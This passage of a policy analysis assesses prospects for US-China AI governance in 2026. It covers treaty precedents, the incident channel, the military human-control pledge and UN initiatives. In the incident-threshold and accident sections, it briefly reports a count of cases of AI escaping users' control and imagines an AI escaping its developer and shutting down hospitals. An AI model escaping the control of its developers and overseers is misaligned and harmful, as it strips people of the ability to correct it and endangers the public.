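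The comparison with ozone is weakest on speed. Scientists first warned about ozone-depleting chemicals in 1974, 13 years before the Montreal Protocol. Finke notes that ozone loss was slow and roughly steady, while AI develops quickly and exponentially. His proposed agreement therefore sets limits first and leaves further study for later, reversing the order governments followed for ozone.

### What the record implies for each form of authority

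| Form of authority | Closest precedent | How long it took | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and hotlines | The Moscow–Washington hotline (1963) | Eight months after the Cuban missile crisis | Rivals can arrange it quickly, but it limits nothing. |
| Shared standards | The Vienna Convention (1985) | 11 years after the first scientific warning | They are achievable and may prepare the way for limits. |
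| Treaty with inspections | The first START treaty (1991) | Nine years after talks began | It is achievable if both powers want it, but it may not survive worse relations. |
| Agency that licenses or inspects | The International Atomic Energy Agency (1957) | Less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it | Inspection is realistic, but power to license the work of great powers would be new. |
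| Joint monopoly on the most dangerous work | The Baruch Plan (1946) | Three years of talks without agreement | It is very unlikely unless both governments are far more frightened than they were in 1946. |
| Federal world state | The resolutions of 1949 and 1950 | Congress never adopted them | It has almost no chance of arriving in time to slow the race. |
| Unitary world state | None that states have seriously negotiated | No attempt to measure | It has even less chance than a federal one. |

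Governments removed much of the Baruch Plan to reach an agreement on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency does not own the world's uranium mines or dangerous nuclear plants. It can report a breach to the Security Council, but the great powers can still veto action there.

The times in the table also don't show how much preparation can help. The United States and Russia negotiated New START in about a year because they could build on the definitions and inspection methods of the first START treaty. In 1946 the supporters of international control had no such groundwork, and the American government lost interest within months of presenting its plan. Negotiators would have a better chance of using a similar opening after an AI accident if engineers had already tested ways to count chips and audit data centres.

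## Whether Washington and Beijing are willing to agree

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Two months later, according to the American government, they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither has accepted any limit on how powerful its AI may become, or shown any sign of accepting an authority that could impose one.

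### The September agreement

Xi Jinping visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI in general.

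The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains the same two commitments but calls the technology "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese list does not mention this. The next exchange was due "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one. These differences matter little in practice because both versions commit the two countries only to talking.

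American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry described the September discussion as the first on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. This gives AI a place in regular meetings between senior officials, but it also means a trade dispute could now interrupt the AI talks. China has broken off security talks over a separate dispute before. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

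A near miss at sea may have made the channel seem more urgent. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss about AI?"), a commentary republished by Huxiu, recounts a CNN report about the American military. In spring 2026, an intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to help assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report wrongly said the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst realised the claim was baseless. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before American and Chinese negotiators met in New York. Neither government has linked the two events, and the timing alone is weak evidence that one led to the other.

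#### Alerts without a threshold

Before the summit, American officials proposed alerts about incidents that threaten national security, but the two governments have not published a definition of an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

The reporting threshold matters because AI systems often misbehave. Huxiu cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of 306 cases in July 2026 in which AI escaped its users' control, or about ten a day. The two governments might overlook the few cases that mattered if they reported every one, but they would learn little from earlier failures if they reported only disasters. Each would also have a reason not to report that a model had escaped, because the report would reveal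 what the model could do and how its developer's security had failed.

The governments also have not announced who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A hotline is useful only if somebody answers it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

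Some people close to the Chinese government want firmer rules. In October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out three aims for the next round of talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November AI dialogue will discuss"). The two countries would agree on what counts as a serious risk, decide which incidents they must report and how quickly, and bring more countries into the discussion. The account also called for consequences if a government failed to report. This would make reporting an obligation rather than a courtesy, though each country could still build whatever it wanted.

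The agreement also leaves out chips. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said American export controls were not on the agenda, according to Huxiu. Most plans for verifying an AI agreement start by counting chips, and access to better chips is the most obvious thing Washington could offer Beijing in return for restraint. Talks that exclude chips can improve communication but cannot make much progress towards a verified limit.

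### What Shenzhen added

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks for the United States, told the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November that he hoped the talks would prevent misunderstandings between the two countries. The two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to the news report *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But comparing tests does not oblige anyone to use them, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

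Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

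If both governments keep to this agreement, it could reduce the danger of an accidental war. It is broader than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent said at one point that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, and at another he mentioned only major operations. A drone that chose its own target during an operation approved by a general would break the first version of the rule but might comply with the second. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

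The Chinese account of the meeting is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military AI. Beijing may accept Bessent's version without having announced it, but an American president who accused China of breaking the rule could not cite a published Chinese commitment.

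| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Regular talks** | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI |
| **Incidents** | A bilateral channel, with no published definition of an incident | The same |
| **Military decisions** | Humans must be involved, at least in major operations | A general call to keep AI under human control |
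| **Limits on developing AI** | None | None |

The November round of the dialogue has left even less of a public record. By early December neither government appeared to have published an account of it or confirmed that it took place as a separate meeting. On 24 November, after the summit, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"), published in Caixin, still described the round as scheduled for that month. It recommended that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Officials may have met privately, and early talks often produce nothing to announce, but there is no public evidence that the round settled any of the questions left open in September.

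The two countries continued to compete. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was still allowed to buy, because it was trying to develop its own. If he is right, an American offer to relax the controls will be worth less to Beijing each year. Bessent also argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American companies to keep their lead. He saw no conflict between this and the military agreement, and a country can indeed keep humans in charge of its weapons while racing to build better AI.

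Personal goodwill has helped. Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a limit on AI would have to last longer than that to be of much use. The trade truce is due to expire sooner, on 10 January 2027. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed, thought the two governments might begin with easier subjects such as farm trade to build trust. This approach is sensible if AI develops slowly enough to leave time for a later agreement on it.

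### Where each government stands on global bodies

The Trump administration has opposed global governance of AI since its first weeks. In February 2025 it refused to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. That September Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected central control of AI by international bodies. When the dialogue with China was announced a year later, he warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and condemned any "globalist scheme of control". In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

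These statements rule out a world authority, but they do not quite rule out a treaty with China, which would not need an international body above the two governments. Trump's dislike of new guardrails is the bigger obstacle to a treaty. A future president could drop that objection and still reject the United Nations as a regulator.

China presents itself as the supporter of global governance. In July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its plan for winning the AI race, Beijing released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. It also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. A year later, Xi again called for shared rules and technical standards.

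The Chinese plan includes infrastructure, data, safety standards and help for poorer countries. It proposes no cap on the development of advanced AI and no inspections of Chinese laboratories. China would gain influence from an organisation that set standards and spread Chinese technology, while giving up little. China's record also suggests that it would not accept being overruled. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected many of its claims in the South China Sea, and Beijing refused to recognise the decision.

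The two governments are closer on sovereignty than their speeches about global governance suggest. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that before meeting Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, Trump said they would discuss protecting their countries from "rogue globalist organizations" such as the International Criminal Court. None of the three countries belongs to that court.

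The same meeting showed how hard it is to get a country that is behind to accept limits. China has more than 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, and Beijing has long resisted formal talks on limiting them. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reported that the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but made no commitments to reduce their arsenals. Beijing is also far behind in AI compute, so it would probably object to a freeze there for the same reason.

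#### What the international initiatives can compel

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created two bodies for AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who review the evidence about AI's risks and benefits. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other groups. Both deal only with civilian AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, and the United States voted against.

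UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants to go further. On 23 November 2026 he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor would have to do most of the persuading. The Security Council could in theory make such a framework binding, but the United States and China each have a veto.

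France has tried to gather a smaller group. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that neither the United States nor China signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, so the initiative includes some of the leading American developers without their government, but it doesn't legally bind those companies.

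| Initiative | What it does or would do | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Lets officials exchange views and warnings | Nothing that either government has published |
| UN scientific panel | Reports on the evidence about civilian AI | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue | Brings governments together to discuss rules | Nothing |
| Guterres's proposed framework | Would set up shared management of AI risks with independent oversight | Only what states agree to, and so far they have agreed to nothing |
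| World AI Cooperation Organization, as China proposed it | Would promote shared standards and access to AI | Nothing from a country that stays out |
| Paris Call | Records promises about testing and alerts | Nothing, though a signatory that broke its word might be embarrassed |

Bodies without legal power can still be useful. A scientific panel could help the two governments agree on how dangerous a new kind of AI is, which would matter if they are in an assurance game and each doubts that the other is worried. Shared tests could later become the conditions of a treaty. But none of these bodies can stop a training run in either country, and none would gain that power just by attracting more members.

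### What could change their minds

Many Americans would accept slower AI in return for more safety. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The treaty poll that Guerreschi cites suggests the same, though its respondents might not support a treaty that allowed Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Few voters choose a candidate because of AI policy, so a president can often ignore their views on it.

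People in China seem more optimistic about AI than Americans. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. They may still support limits on superintelligence, because people can like current AI products and fear a system that nobody controls. China has no competitive national elections, so Xi is unlikely to sign an AI treaty because of a poll, though he may worry about unemployment or unrest if AI causes them.

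American law also makes it hard for Washington to commit to a lasting agreement. A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, so members of both parties would have to vote for it. A president could make a less formal agreement without that vote, but the next president could abandon it just as easily. China would have to consider this before giving up anything it could not quickly get back.

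Companies' interests depend on an agreement's terms. A ban on larger training runs would let the leading companies keep selling their existing models with less fear of being overtaken, but it would disappoint investors who had paid for rapid growth. Chipmakers would lose sales if data centres stopped expanding. A deal that reopened the Chinese market would help Nvidia and hurt Huawei, which benefits when American rules keep its main competitor out. Some companies in each country would support a given deal, but those with the most to lose would lobby hard against it.

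A serious accident is more likely than any of these pressures to change official policy quickly. Both governments might agree to limits if an AI escaped its developer's control and shut down hospitals in several countries. They would find it harder to agree if an American system damaged only China. Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack, and Washington might not yet know what had happened. The incident channel would be most valuable then, because an early and honest warning could keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for an act of war.

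An accident could also come too late or prompt the wrong response. If criminals used AI to cause terrible harm, governments might tighten security and keep racing. If the accident happened after AI had begun to improve itself very quickly, they might have no time to negotiate.

Washington and Beijing could also learn more about each other without waiting for a disaster. American officials say they cannot pause because China would not, but neither government seems to have publicly offered to accept a verified limit if the other does the same. Such an offer would risk little, since a refusal would leave both countries where they are now. It would also be better evidence than general statements about safety of whether each country prefers mutual restraint to racing, because a country that was only pretending to want restraint would have to reject the offer or dispute the inspections.

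### How likely each outcome is

The estimates below run to the end of 2028, just before Trump's term ends. They are rough judgements, and a reasonable person could halve or double most of them.

| Outcome by the end of 2028 | Rough chance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| At least one more official discussion of AI | 95% | Both leaders have already endorsed it, and it costs them little. |
| A working incident channel with agreed thresholds | 60% | Both want to avoid a misunderstanding, but defining an incident could reveal secrets. |
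| Both countries require outside tests before the release of the most powerful models | 20% | Each could pass its own law, but Trump dislikes new guardrails. |
| A verified limit on developing advanced AI | 5% | Neither government has asked for one, and the talks exclude chips. |
| A world government, or an AI authority able to overrule both countries | Far below 1% | Both would have to give up a power that they are determined to keep. |

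More dialogue is likely even if relations worsen a little. The two countries kept talking in September although American agencies had accused six Chinese companies that month of copying American models through distillation. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts feared new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington would test the relationship. A crisis over Taiwan could stop the talks for months or years, though it would also increase the need for an incident channel.

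The estimate for a verified limit, just under 5 per cent, combines several guesses. The first is a 40 per cent chance that an AI accident badly frightens both governments by the end of 2028. After such an accident, there might be a 25 per cent chance that both would want a binding limit and, if they did, a 40 per cent chance that they could agree on checks and start using them in time. Multiplying these gives 4 per cent. Without an accident, the chance that both would want a limit might be only 3 per cent, which adds about 0.7 percentage points if the chance of agreeing on checks in time is the same.

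This calculation also suggests where effort would do most good. If engineers and diplomats prepared well enough to raise the chance of finishing a deal from 40 to 70 per cent, the total would rise to about 8 per cent. If researchers persuaded both governments to take the danger more seriously, and so doubled the chance of their wanting a limit after an accident to 50 per cent, the total would be nearly 9 per cent. Either change would be a large improvement for modest effort, and both together would raise the total to about 15 per cent, though an agreement would still be unlikely.

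Preparation would help much less with a world government, because both countries would also have to give up their vetoes and their right to leave. Nothing either government said or signed in 2026 suggests that it would do so.

A verified limit may become more likely after January 2029, when a new American president could take a different view. But if Kokotajlo is right about how soon AI will automate AI research, the two countries would then be negotiating during the race's most dangerous stage.
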